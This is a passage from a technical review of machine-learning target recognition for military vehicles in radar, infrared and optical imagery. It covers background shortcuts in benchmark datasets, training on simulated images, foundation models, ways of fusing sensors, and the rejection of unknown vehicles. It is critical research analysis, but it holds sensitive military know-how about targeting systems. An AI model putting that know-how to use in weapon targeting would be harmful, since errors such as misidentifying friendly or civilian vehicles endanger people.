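Across eight networks, the real share of clutter ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the best test accuracy (98.2%), a smaller version of ConvNeXt, had the highest share for clutter (50%) and the lowest for the vehicle (27%). On this test, a higher score does not mean that a network relies more on the vehicle. The exact shares are less certain because the outlines of the regions came from computer models of the vehicles and did not always fit the images.

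Li and colleagues also found part of the reason the networks relied on the ground. The ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's differed between vehicle classes, and these differences were similar in the training and test sets. When they randomised the ratio by making the ground brighter or darker, the share that clutter contributed to the classification fell. The larger networks still used the ground, probably by recognising its texture.

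Researchers had known about the problem for much longer. Shaya traces this knowledge to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly because training and test images shared the same clutter. Shaya also summarises later work by Belloni and colleagues, who took a network that scored 98% and removed the background only at test time. Accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 27% when they removed the vehicle instead. Both drops may be partly due to the network not having trained on images with parts removed.

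This resembles a story that people in AI have told for decades. An army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It seems to work perfectly, but then someone notices that the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and the others on cloudy days, so the network has only learned to tell the weather apart. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online history of the story, concludes that this probably never happened. Versions disagree about whether the tanks appear on the sunny or the cloudy days, and in some the network instead detects the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. Nobody has produced a primary source, and the earliest full versions in the collection date from the early 1990s.

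A real project lay behind the story, or at least resembled it. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their group also removed overall brightness from the images during preparatory work, which would have made it hard for the system to learn to tell them apart by the weather. The story may have begun with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who raised the possibility of such a mistake at a conference in the 1960s.

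MSTAR is a better example of the danger than the legend because other researchers can repeat the experiments. Its results are also less clear-cut, since the networks learned a good deal about the vehicles as well as the grass.

### Training on simulated images

Simulation can break the link between vehicle and ground, because software can place any vehicle on any surface. As with infrared, however, simulated images differ from real ones. The SAMPLE dataset (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), published by the US Air Force Research Laboratory in 2019, lets researchers measure how much this difference matters. It contains 1,345 measured images from the MSTAR programme, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. Five of its ten vehicles are Soviet designs and five are American, including the M1 tank and the M35 truck. Narayanan and colleagues,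 who used its simulated optical images to compare ways of combining sensors, say the computer models match the actual vehicles to within centimetres.

In the most demanding version of the test, a network trains only on simulated images and then classifies measured ones. A team led by Nathan Inkawhich reached almost 95% accuracy in 2021, but under favourable conditions. The images cover only a 70-degree range of directions and leave out the views from straight ahead, behind and the side, which may be the hardest. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds that the makers of SAMPLE shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with the one in the matching simulated image, which nobody could do for an unknown vehicle in the field. In a slightly less favourable test, accuracy fell to 66%.

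In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) worked without a close match between 3D model and vehicle. They took one ready-made 3D model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet and simulated 21,600 images from all directions, at depression angles of 16 to 18 degrees. During training, the software randomly varied the resolution, the noise, the background and the vehicle's position. The networks then classified the real MSTAR images taken at 15 degrees.

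The simulated ground turned out to matter a great deal. Part of a radar pulse bounces from the vehicle to the ground, or the other way round, before it returns, so the surface changes the appearance of the vehicle itself:

| Simulated ground | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Nine rough surfaces | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| Mixture of the nine, average of five networks | 87% |

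The best single surface resembled moderately rough bare soil, but Camus and colleagues could identify it only by testing on the real images. Training on the mixture of surfaces avoids that choice but still requires knowledge of the radar, because the simulation copied the resolution and noise of the MSTAR sensor. The French defence ministry paid for the work, and most of the team belong to the company that develops the simulator.

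A score of 87% may be better evidence of vehicle recognition than a score of 99%. The networks that scored 87% were trained on random artificial backgrounds, so they could not learn to associate each vehicle with a particular patch of grass.

### ATRNet-STAR and changed conditions

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, spent nearly two years building ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, which they considered outdated and too easy. A radar on a drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to heavy trucks, in a city, at a factory, in woodland, and on sandstone and bare soil. The radar used two wavelength bands and depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The vehicles sit off-centre in the chips, and buildings or trees partly hide some of them.

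The paper gives a total of 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 separate images. These include repeated views, because the radar recorded each scene in four polarisations (combinations of the orientations of the waves it sends and receives).

The basic test uses a random 70% of the images for training and the rest for testing. If the selection treated the four polarisations of a view as separate images, about 97% of the test images share a view with at least one training image. This is the same weakness as random sampling of film frames in the infrared collections. The other tests change one condition at a time. The table shows ConvNeXt's scores and the best score among the ten methods that Liu and colleagues tried. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

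| Difference between training and test | ConvNeXt | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Wavelength band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Side of the vehicle, from a 60° range to all others | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 33.6% |

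The tests under changed conditions also had fewer training images. The change-of-scene test had about 20,000 instead of 68,000. This accounts for only a small part of the drop, because ConvNeXt still scored 81.6% in another test that had similar conditions throughout but only 18,000 training images and ten more classes.

Shaya repeated the masking experiments on this collection to see how much of the problem came from the background. The next table gives the results for ConvNeXt. The networks in the last two rows were trained on fewer images than Liu and colleagues used, or with different settings, so the scores for full chips differ somewhat.

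| Test | Full chip | Background only | Vehicle area only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard split | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

Using several scenes did not remove the shortcut, because the random split puts images from every scene in both the training and test sets. On new scenes the background reduced accuracy, and hiding it brought a gain of 8 points. That gain is small compared with the 74-point drop from the same network's 96.8% accuracy on familiar scenes. Buildings and trees that hide the vehicle or add their own echoes probably explain much of the rest. The experiment may also understate the effect of the background. The square left visible was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box only 45, so more than two thirds of the square was still ground.

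Shaya trained every network on 230 images per vehicle type to isolate the effect of the depression angle from that of the number of images. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% when tested at 45 degrees, while one trained at 15, 30 and 60 degrees scored 66.6% because it had fewer images from the most useful angle. The result might be different with more images at every angle.

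The steepest view was the hardest to transfer to from any other angle. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the brightest reflecting points all change fastest at steep angles, but did not test this. Simple geometry supports this for layover but contradicts it for shadows. The top of a vehicle 2.2 metres high appears shifted towards the radar by 0.6 metres at a depression angle of 15 degrees, 1.3 at 30, 2.2 at 45 and 3.8 at 60, so layover changes most at steep angles. Over the same angles, the shadow shrinks from 8.2 metres to 3.8, 2.2 and 1.3, so it changes most at shallow ones.

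### Large pretrained radar models

Since 2024, several groups have tried to overcome these weaknesses with foundation models. Such a model first learns general features from many unlabelled images, and users then adapt it to a particular task with fewer labelled ones. *SARATR-X* (2024), which describes itself as the first attempt at a foundation model for radar target recognition, used 180,000 radar images for training. The network learns by predicting hidden parts of each image.

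Photographs are far more plentiful than radar images, but features learned from them transfer poorly to radar. Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, compared sixteen pretrained networks without adjusting their weights. Each test image received the label of the training image with the most similar features. DINOv3, a model with 6.7 billion weights trained on photographs from the web, scored 72.9% on MSTAR. A model with 86 million weights scored 96.5% after extra training on about 110,000 radar images. On ATRNet-STAR's change-of-scene test, the two models scored 6.3% and 20.8%. Adapting the smaller model to the task raised its score only to 27.1%.

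Another version of the same model reached 47.6% on the test with new scenes, but its pretraining had included unlabelled images of those scenes. These were the training images from ATRNet-STAR's random split, which covers all five scenes. Both tests divide the same pool of images, so roughly 70% of the images in the scene test must have appeared in pretraining. The result therefore does not show how well the model would recognise vehicles in scenes absent from its pretraining data. It is still useful, because an armed force may be able to collect unlabelled images of an area long before it has labelled ones.

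Pretraining on radar images can strengthen the background shortcut. When Shaya tested SARATR-X on the chips without vehicles, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR's random split, four to six points more than ConvNeXt. Both scored 99.1% on full MSTAR chips, so the standard test did not show this difference. One possible reason for the difference is that a network trained to fill in missing parts of radar images becomes good at modelling terrain.

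The 2026 models are larger and need fewer labels. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, pretrained a network on about 320,000 images to predict stable structures, such as edges at several scales, instead of speckled pixels. With only a few labelled examples of each class, it scored 98.7% on MSTAR and 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR. The pretraining images included 12,092 from MSTAR and 68,091 from ATRNet-STAR, so pretraining had already covered much of the same ground. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, used more than 360,000 images. Part of their method adds artificial speckle to one copy of an image and trains the network to represent each spot the same way as in the cleaner copy. This should reduce sensitivity to speckle, but both copies show the same vehicle on the same ground, so it does not train the network to ignore the background. *Cross-modal learning for SAR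 target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) uses DINOv3's features from optical images to guide the training of a radar classifier, which then works on radar alone.

### From image chips to the field

A network that fails on these benchmarks when only the scene changes will probably fail in the field, where scene, angle and the vehicle's condition can all change together. A good result is less informative, because the network may still fail in the field, and only military trials and records of use can show how often.

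The chips also do not test most of the work of searching, because each one contains a vehicle from the list. A classifier's score on them therefore does not include false alarms on empty ground. If a chip covers a square 20 metres wide, a square kilometre contains 2,500 such squares, nearly all without a vehicle. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of these would produce about 25 false alarms per square kilometre, whatever its score on MSTAR. ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian vehicles and MSTAR almost only military ones, so neither collection alone can show how often software would mistake an ordinary truck or bus for a tank.

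A fielded system normally has the radar's viewing angle and a library of reference images, but the library will have gaps. Shaya simulated this by training a network on 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees and on another ten only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network recognised the first group 68.6% of the time and the second only 9.0%. When no vehicle type had training images at 60 degrees, the average was 22.4%, so adding these images for most types made recognition worse for the types still without them. The network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate a steep view with those types.

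This problem differs from that of vehicle types missing from the training data, because the network had trained on every type from some angle. Shaya calls the errors confident, but the paper reports only the labels, not the confidence scores. The suggested remedy, which does not require a better network, is for the software to check how far the viewing angle is from that of the nearest reference image for each candidate type, and to pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large.

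## Experiments that compare ways of combining sensors

Radar, infrared and optical sensors fail under different conditions, so a system that combines two of them might still recognise a vehicle when one fails. Engineers call this sensor fusion. In the experiments described here, the term means combining what two sensors record about the same object. This is narrower than what targeting software such as Maven Smart System does.

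### Three points at which to combine images

Channel fusion, also called early or pixel-level fusion, combines the images at the network's input. A network designed for colour photographs takes three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The designer feeds the radar image into one of these channels and the optical image into another. Every filter in the first layer has separate weights for each channel and adds up the results. With x₁ for the radar image and x₂ for the optical one, the filter computes

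y(i, j) = f( b + Σ w₁(r, s) · x₁(i + r, j + s) + Σ w₂(r, s) · x₂(i + r, j + s) ).

A filter can respond to a bright echo that coincides with a dark edge, but only if each pixel shows the same part of the vehicle in both images.

Feature-level fusion, or middle fusion, gives each sensor its own network. Each network filters and pools its image down to a list of numbers. ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, produces 512. The software joins the two lists end to end, and a shared final stage learns to turn the 1,024 numbers into one set of class scores. That stage can learn combinations, for instance that a certain radar feature indicates a T-72 only when a certain optical feature is also present.

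In decision-level fusion, also called late fusion, each network produces its own class scores and the software combines only those scores, often by averaging them. In this invented example, the vehicle is a T-72.

| | T-72 | M60 | Cargo truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar network | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Optical network | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The radar network classifies the vehicle as the truck and the optical network classifies it as the M60, so both are wrong. But both rank the T-72 a close second and differ on everything else, so the average correctly identifies the T-72.

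Averaging can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the vehicle is a T-72. The optical network gives the T-72 0.60 and the M60 0.30, while the overconfident radar network gives them 0.08 and 0.90. The averages are 0.34 for the T-72 and 0.60 for the M60, so the combined result is wrong.

### A test on matched radar and optical images

Narayanan, Wood and Lewis (2023), in *Assessment of Various Multimodal Fusion Approaches Using Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)*, compared all three schemes on the ten vehicle types of SAMPLE, the US Air Force collection of paired images. They trained on 3,704 pairs of radar and optical images and tested on 2,693 pairs taken from a slightly steeper angle. Because results vary between training runs, they ran every method 50 times and reported the averages.

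The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18 and of a simpler network with six layers of filters. The fourth column is the plain average of the ten accuracies the paper lists for individual vehicle types.

| Method | ResNet18 | Simpler network | ResNet18, average of ten types | ResNet18 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 82.8% | 71.8% | 83.0% | 45 MB |
| Optical alone | 80.3% | 68.2% | 88.9% | 45 MB |
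| Channel fusion | 88.9% | not tested | 88.8% | 45 MB |
| Feature-level fusion | 90.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% | 90 MB |
| Decision-level fusion | 95.6% | 83.4% | 95.8% | 90 MB |

Decision-level fusion performed best with both networks. It needs twice the memory of a single network, but using that memory for a larger network on one sensor improved results much less. ResNet50, which takes up 100 MB, scored 85.5% on radar alone. Channel fusion used less memory but was no faster, as all three schemes took about 3.3 milliseconds per pair.

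The overall scores do not show how often American M1 tanks were mistaken for T-72s. This error is serious for an army that fields the M1 and faces the T-72, because it can lead to an attack on its own side. With optical images alone, ResNet18 labelled 15% of the M1s as T-72s. Channel fusion raised this to 31%, while decision-level fusion reduced it to 8%. Channel fusion had a higher overall score than radar or optical images alone, but it recognised only 63% of the M1s correctly, compared with 81% for radar and 76% for optical images.

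Decision-level fusion also did worse on one vehicle, recognising 83% of the M60s, against 87% for optical images alone. Its most striking gain was on the T-72 with the simpler network, which recognised 26% from radar images and 68% from optical images. Averaging the two sets of scores raised this to 87%. As in the invented example, the right class can get the highest average score when the two networks favour different wrong classes.

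The paper is inconsistent on several points. Its summary table gives an accuracy of 82.8% for radar and 80.3% for optical images, but parts of the text swap these figures. The accuracies for individual vehicle types support 82.8% for radar, but those for optical images average 88.9%, which is 8.6 points above the figure in the table. Uneven numbers of test images per vehicle type could explain this gap only if most of the images showed the few types that the optical network recognised worst. For the other four methods, the table's figure and the average across vehicle types differ by no more than 1.4 points.

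This discrepancy affects the conclusion. If the optical network really scored about 89%, channel fusion added nothing to it and feature-level fusion added at most one or two percentage points. Decision-level fusion would still lead by about seven percentage points.

The abstract also states that channel fusion using ResNet was more accurate "in every equivalent scenario", although decision-level fusion beat it by 6.7 points. The conclusion uses almost the same words to compare ResNet18 with the simpler network, so the abstract probably garbles that finding. The abstract describes the radar images as measured, but the methods section describes both the radar and the optical images as simulated. The methods section is more likely to be correct, because the study used 7,050 pairs and the published SAMPLE collection has only 1,345 measured radar images.

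### Why shared errors matter

Combining two sensors helps most when they fail on different images. If ResNet18 is wrong on 17.2% of radar images and 19.7% of optical images, and the errors are independent, both networks are wrong on 3.4% of pairs (0.172 × 0.197). The accuracies by vehicle type suggest an optical error of 11.1% instead, which would lower this to 1.9%. Decision-level fusion was wrong on 4.4% of pairs, close to the error rate it would have if it always chose the right answer when at least one network had it.

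If the errors are correlated, a second sensor helps less. For error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √( e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂) ).

With error rates of 17.2% and 19.7%, both networks would fail on 3.4% of pairs if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors would raise that share to 10.9%.

The images that Narayanan and colleagues used make the two sensors' errors more likely to be independent. Both images in each pair show a complete vehicle from the same direction, with no tree, smoke or cloud in the way. The remaining difficulties mostly affect one sensor, such as speckle in the radar image or two hulls with similar outlines in the optical one. The simulators also built both images from the same three-dimensional model. If that model lacks a toolbox or has the wrong wheels, the mistake appears in both the training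 and test images and does not lower the measured accuracy.

In the field, one cause can affect both sensors. A building may hide half the vehicle from both, and heavy rain weakens optical images and some radar signals. Extra equipment on the hull changes both the vehicle's outline and its radar echoes. An opponent who knows that both sensors are in use also has a reason to deceive both. Darkness makes only the optical sensor unusable, so both networks fail whenever the radar network does, which is on about 17% of images instead of 3.4%.

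Some of the gain may not have required a second sensor. A network's errors depend partly on its random starting weights. For one vehicle, the 2S1 howitzer, the radar network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across training runs. Averaging two separately trained radar networks would cancel some of these chance errors. The study did not test this, so it cannot show how much of the 13-point gain over radar came from the optical images.

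Sensors that measure very different properties are more likely to make independent errors. Ballan, Melo and colleagues tested this in 2024 on real ships in the port of Rotterdam, in *EO and radar fusion for fine-grained target classification*. One classifier used camera images, and the other used the ship's length and width and its speed and acceleration along a radar track. The data consisted of 445 samples from 144 ships, and no ship appeared in both the training and test sets. Decision-level fusion did better than either classifier alone. However, the lengths and widths came from the ships' own identification broadcasts, which a military vehicle would not provide to an opponent.

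### Real radar and optical images

The aerial-view challenge was first held in 2021 and ran again in later years. The 2021 round used real radar and optical images of ten civilian vehicle types, from sedans and buses to flatbed trucks with trailers. The organisers, Liu and colleagues, released 285,772 labelled pairs of radar and optical images for training, 82% of which showed sedans. The blind test had 200 pairs of each type, so random guessing would score 10%. The round had two contests. Entrants could train on both kinds of image in each, but one contest provided only radar images for the test while the other provided both.

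| Place | Radar only at test time | Radar and optical |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34.62% | 46.85% |
| Second | 26.63% | 34.63% |
| Third | 26.39% | 26.51% |
| Fourth | 26.03% | 26.03% |
| Fifth | 25.06% | 25.06% |
| Organisers' baseline | 15.87% | 19.23% |

The best entry with two sensors beat the best with one by 12 points, but from third place down the scores in the two rankings hardly differ. Of the two teams that appear in both rankings, one rose from 23.00% to 25.06% with the second sensor and the other fell from 26.03% to 21.07%. There was no contest for optical images alone, so the results cannot show whether the winner would have done as well without the radar.

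The competition results are also weak evidence about which way of combining sensors works better. The second-placed team used channel fusion, with two copies of the optical image and one of the radar image in the three channels. The third-placed team averaged the scores of two networks and did eight points worse, the reverse of what Narayanan and colleagues found. But the second-placed team also used much larger networks pretrained on photographs and trained them on the unlabelled test images, while the third-placed team's network had only 373,130 weights.

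Other results on the same collection are much higher. *Regulating Modality Utilization within Multimodal Fusion Networks* (Singh, Saber and colleagues, 2024) reports 97.5% with optical images alone, 84.9% with radar alone and 97.8% with feature-level fusion. The study took the first 624 images of each vehicle type, trained on 524 and tested on 100. Given these image counts, the test images must have come from the challenge's training set. Many may have shown the same individual vehicles as the images used for training, since the chips come from larger aerial images. The winner of the radar contest had already found that scores on its own held-back images were a poor guide to the blind test, where a network that had done worse on those images scored higher.

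### When one sensor dominates or fails

A network that receives two images does not necessarily use both. Singh and colleagues measured this by shuffling one sensor's images, so that each optical image came with the radar image of some other vehicle. They then recorded how much the network's loss changed, the loss being the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If L is the loss on correctly matched pairs and Lᵢ the loss after shuffling sensor i, the network's reliance on that sensor is

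Uᵢ = |L − Lᵢ| / ( |L − L₁| + |L − L₂| ).

Suppose the loss is 0.10 on matched pairs, 0.12 after shuffling the radar images and 2.10 after shuffling the optical ones. The loss rises by 0.02 in the first case and 2.00 in the second, so radar accounts for only about 1% of the network's total reliance on the two sensors.

The real network's reliance was even more uneven, at 99.59% on optical images and 0.40% on radar. It outperformed optical images alone by 0.3 points, or three of the 1,000 test images. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of cloudy scenes in the data. When clear optical images are nearly always sufficient, training leaves few errors for the radar to correct, so the network learns little from it. The network would then have little ability to use radar when clouds obscure the optical images.

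Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss whenever reliance on a chosen sensor departs from a target:

total loss = classification loss + λ (U − target)².

The factor λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers trained networks with different target levels of reliance on optical images, then added random noise to the optical test images. Under the heaviest noise, a network with a 75% target scored 81.4%, compared with 73.7% for one that relied almost completely on optical images. On clean images, the network with the 75% target did slightly worse, scoring 92.8% compared with 95.1%.

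The choice of 75% is less certain than these figures suggest. That network averaged 85.0% across clean and noisy images, but one with a target of zero optical reliance averaged 85.6%. Random noise is also a milder test than cloud or darkness, which can completely hide the vehicle in the optical image.

If one sensor provides no image, channel-level and feature-level networks receive a combination of inputs that may not have been in their training data. Designers can prepare them for this by blanking one input at random during training. Decision-level fusion is simpler to adapt because the software can leave out the missing sensor's scores, but it must first detect that the sensor has failed. A network that receives a black image still produces class scores, and if it gives "truck" a score of 0.8 for every black image, averaging will shift every combined result towards "truck".

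One way to limit such damage is to weight the sensors by how far each deserves trust. Kim, Song and Kim (2018), in *Double Weight-Based SAR and Infrared Sensor Fusion for Automatic Ground Target Recognition*, applied two weights to each sensor's scores before adding them up. In simplified form, the combined score for class k is

S(k) = β₁ α₁(k) p₁(k) + β₂ α₂(k) p₂(k),

where p₁ and p₂ are the softmax values from radar and infrared. The weight α depends on how accurately that sensor recognised class k in an earlier evaluation. If infrared confused T-72s with other tanks, its score for the T-72 counts for less.

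The weight β changes with every image because it depends on the entropy of the network's scores, H = −Σ p ln p, which is low when one class stands out and high when the scores are nearly equal. For example, scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 have an entropy of about 0.52, while three equal scores have an entropy of 1.10. A blurred infrared image that leads to nearly equal scores therefore has little influence on the result.

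On simulated images of 16 vehicle types, this scheme did better than either sensor alone, either weight alone or a standard method based on probability theory. A small neural network that learned to combine the weighted scores did better still. Neither weight fully solves the problem of a failed sensor. Low entropy means only that a network's scores strongly favour one vehicle type, which may be the wrong one when the vehicle is unfamiliar. The α weights reflect the conditions of the earlier evaluation, so they could weight infrared too heavily in rain if the evaluation took place in dry weather.

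### Misaligned images

Channel fusion requires matching pixels in the two images to show the same spot. Two cameras side by side have slightly different views, and they usually differ in resolution and field of view. If the images are misaligned by a few pixels, the network's first layer combines the edge of a vehicle in one image with the ground beside it in the other.

Two civilian studies compared ways of combining sensors on real images. The first, *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues, 2026), used a camera drone to find other drones. Early fusion replaced the blue channel of a colour image with a thermal image. Late fusion ran separate detectors on the colour and thermal images and merged the resulting boxes. On 400 aligned pairs, early fusion scored 75.7% and late fusion 72% in mean average precision (mAP), with a required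 overlap of 50% between predicted and true boxes.

The difference may be due more to how the software merged the boxes than to recognition. When the centres of two boxes were within 50 pixels of each other, the software averaged the centres and kept the larger width and height. Suppose one detector draws a correct box of 40 by 20 pixels and the other draws a box of 20 by 45 pixels around the same centre. The merged box measures 40 by 45 pixels, so the correct box fills only 44% of it and the detection counts as an error. The software also kept every box that only one detector had drawn, which retained drones that one camera missed but also the false alarms of both.

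De Zan and colleagues did not report single-sensor scores for that comparison. In a separate test on 100 images, early fusion scored 97.8%, slightly more than the 97.0% for colour images alone. On a stricter measure that also requires closer overlaps, its lead grew from 0.8 to 7.4 points, so the thermal channel mainly helped to place the boxes more exactly. All the flights took place between morning and mid-afternoon, so the study did not test late fusion at night, when De Zan and colleagues expect it to be useful because the thermal detector can continue alone.

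In the second study, *Fusion or Confusion*, Dionne-Pierre, Foucher and colleagues (2025) looked for heron nests in visible and thermal images from a drone. They had to discard 61% of the image pairs that contained herons or nests because the software could not align them well enough. Areas of water were especially hard to align because they have few details that appear in both kinds of image.

Neither scheme was consistently better on the remaining pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

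| | Occupied nests | Empty nests | Herons outside nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the test | 316 | 35 | 20 |
| Visible images alone | 90.2% | 44.0% | 35.7% |
| Early fusion | 88.8% | 49.1% | 55.6% |
| Late fusion | 93.0% | 44.4% | 38.1% |

Late fusion did best on occupied nests. Its decision tree, trained to determine when each detector was reliable, identified 90% of the false alarms. Dionne-Pierre and colleagues explain that the two cameras seldom produced the same false alarm, which is some evidence from real images for the independence that decision-level fusion needs. Early fusion did best on the two rare classes, but there were only 20 herons outside nests, so a few birds could change that result.

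Even so, Dionne-Pierre and colleagues recommend the visible camera alone for complete surveys of heron colonies. The fused scores cover only the image pairs that could be aligned, and a survey that loses more than half of its images will miss nests, however well it scores on the rest. Late fusion tolerates looser alignment, so it would have kept many more images if both schemes had not been required to use the same set. A military test that reports accuracy only on well-aligned pairs would overstate the value of fusion in the same way.

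Feature-level networks can learn to tolerate some misalignment. *FDCT* describes one that separates each image into coarse structure and fine detail. During training, it learns to produce similar features for visible and infrared images of the same object, and different features for images of different objects. The table shows its accuracy on four collections. The single-sensor scores come from ResNet-50.

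| Collection | Better single sensor | *FDCT* | Three rival fusion methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIAC, mostly military vehicles | 98.67% | 99.29% | 99.03% to 99.25% |
| VAIS, ships | 88.00% | 96.82% | 88.62% to 96.63% |
| VEDAI, civilian objects from the air | 86.11% | 97.97% | 86.67% to 90.10% |
| FLIR, military vehicles in two infrared bands | 91.43% | 94.68% | 91.26% to 94.68% |

Results on the DSIAC images leave little room for improvement, and the random split put near-identical film frames into both the training and test sets. On the FLIR images, one rival method scored slightly lower than the better sensor did alone. The FLIR test set had only about 92 image pairs, so even the 3.25-point gain for *FDCT* amounts to about three pairs.

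*FDCT* gained the most, nearly 12 points, on the aerial images in VEDAI, where three competing methods gained only 0.6 to 4 points from the same two sensors. Most of the improvement therefore came from the network's design or more careful tuning, not simply from adding a sensor. Removing any one of its three alignment steps lowered its score by at most 1.9 points. *FDCT* with only one sensor would have been a fairer baseline than ResNet-50, which is a less elaborate network.

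### What decides which scheme wins

None of these studies compares all three schemes on real images of military vehicles, but the results suggest which circumstances favour each one. The position of the sensors probably matters most. If both sensors sit on the same mount and record at the same moment, channel and feature-level fusion can use details that coincide in the two images. This is most useful when the task includes locating the object exactly, as in the drone study.

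Kim and colleagues considered a different situation, in which an aircraft's radar views an area from a low angle and an infrared camera on a drone or satellite looks straight down. The vehicles may also move between the two recordings. The pixels in the two images then cannot line up, so they chose decision-level fusion. The software must still match each vehicle in one image to the same vehicle in the other, and they assumed that a person or another program had already done this. In a column of similar trucks and tanks, a wrong match would make the software average the scores of two different vehicles.

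Training data may limit the choice of fusion method as much as geometry does. Channel and feature-level fusion usually need many matched pairs of images. For decision-level fusion, each network can learn from its own collection if both use the same list of vehicles. Kim and colleagues found no public collection of military vehicles with matching radar and infrared images, so they had to simulate one. With little matched data, a joint network may also learn to use only the easier sensor, as happened with the challenge images.

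When the images are aligned and matched pairs are plentiful, the better method depends on the errors the separate networks make. Averaging their scores works well if the two networks fail on different images and are less confident when they are wrong. If one is often confidently wrong, its mistakes carry over into the average, and a joint network trained on the same conditions can do better. A joint network also has the advantage when recognition depends on how features in the two images line up, such as a hot spot beneath a particular hatch, because separate networks reduce their images to class scores before the images can be compared.

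Before choosing a scheme for actual use, an armed force would need to compare it with the better single sensor on the same images, including those that could not be aligned, and then test it with each sensor degraded or removed in turn. Narayanan and colleagues obtained 95.6% on complete, matched, simulated pairs, so their result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a drone and a radar aircraft that observe the same road at different times.

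## Tests with unknown, hidden and disguised vehicles

Most of the tests described so far use vehicles in plain view, of types the network was trained to recognize. Real roads also carry other types of vehicles, and some military vehicles may be hidden or disguised. A system trained only on military equipment, for example, has a fixed list of military labels and therefore no correct label for a civilian pickup truck.

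### Rejecting unknown vehicles

Open-set recognition is the task of naming objects from known classes and declining to name any others. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) says this is hard partly because the objects missing from a system's training data are far more varied than those in it. The simplest method is to require the minimum confidence mentioned earlier. Other methods check whether an object resembles the training images of the class it was assigned to.

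To test whether software can recognise that a vehicle is unknown, researchers remove some vehicle types from a labelled collection before training and include them in the test. It is a false acceptance if the software gives a removed type any label other than "unknown". If it labels a type it was trained on as "unknown", it has missed a known vehicle.

Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, ran this test on the infrared images that DSIAC distributes. They left an ordinary classifier unchanged and added a second network, the detector, which learns to give a high output s for members of each known class. The software compares s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for genuine members of that class:

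s′ = (s − μ) / σ.

The method then multiplies s′ by the classifier's softmax value and labels the vehicle "unknown" if the product is below a threshold T for every class. Suppose the detector's output for real BTR-70 carriers has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier labels the pickup a BTR-70 with a softmax value of 0.9, but the detector's output is only 0.5, three standard deviations below the mean, so s′ is −3 and the product is −2.7. For a real BTR-70 with a detector output of 0.85 and the same softmax value, the product is 0.45. A threshold of 0.2 separates the two, but it would also reject a real BTR-70 whose detector output was slightly below average.

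The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen known vehicle scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Known types | Unknown types | AUC, new method | AUC, three older methods | Accuracy on known types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military | Pickup, SUV, T-72, ZSU-23-4 | 0.90 | 0.56 to 0.80 | 82.9% |
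| Five tracked | Six wheeled, including pickup and SUV | 0.79 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 78.7% |
| Six wheeled, including pickup and SUV | Five tracked | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.80 | 69.9% |

The second row is the most worrying for the driver of the pickup. One of the older methods in it, essentially a well-trained classifier with a confidence threshold, identified 78.3% of the known vehicles correctly, about as many as the new method. But its AUC was only 0.53, so its confidence hardly distinguished known vehicles from unknown ones. Accuracy on known types is therefore a poor guide to how well a method rejects unknown ones. In the first test, using a different network raised the new method's accuracy by one percentage point but lowered its AUC from 0.90 to 0.82.

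An AUC does not show how many trucks get through at a given threshold. For a rough idea, assume that the scores of known and unknown vehicles follow bell curves of equal width:

| Known vehicles kept | Unknown vehicles accepted, AUC 0.90 | Unknown vehicles accepted, AUC 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44% | 69% |
| 90% | 31% | 56% |
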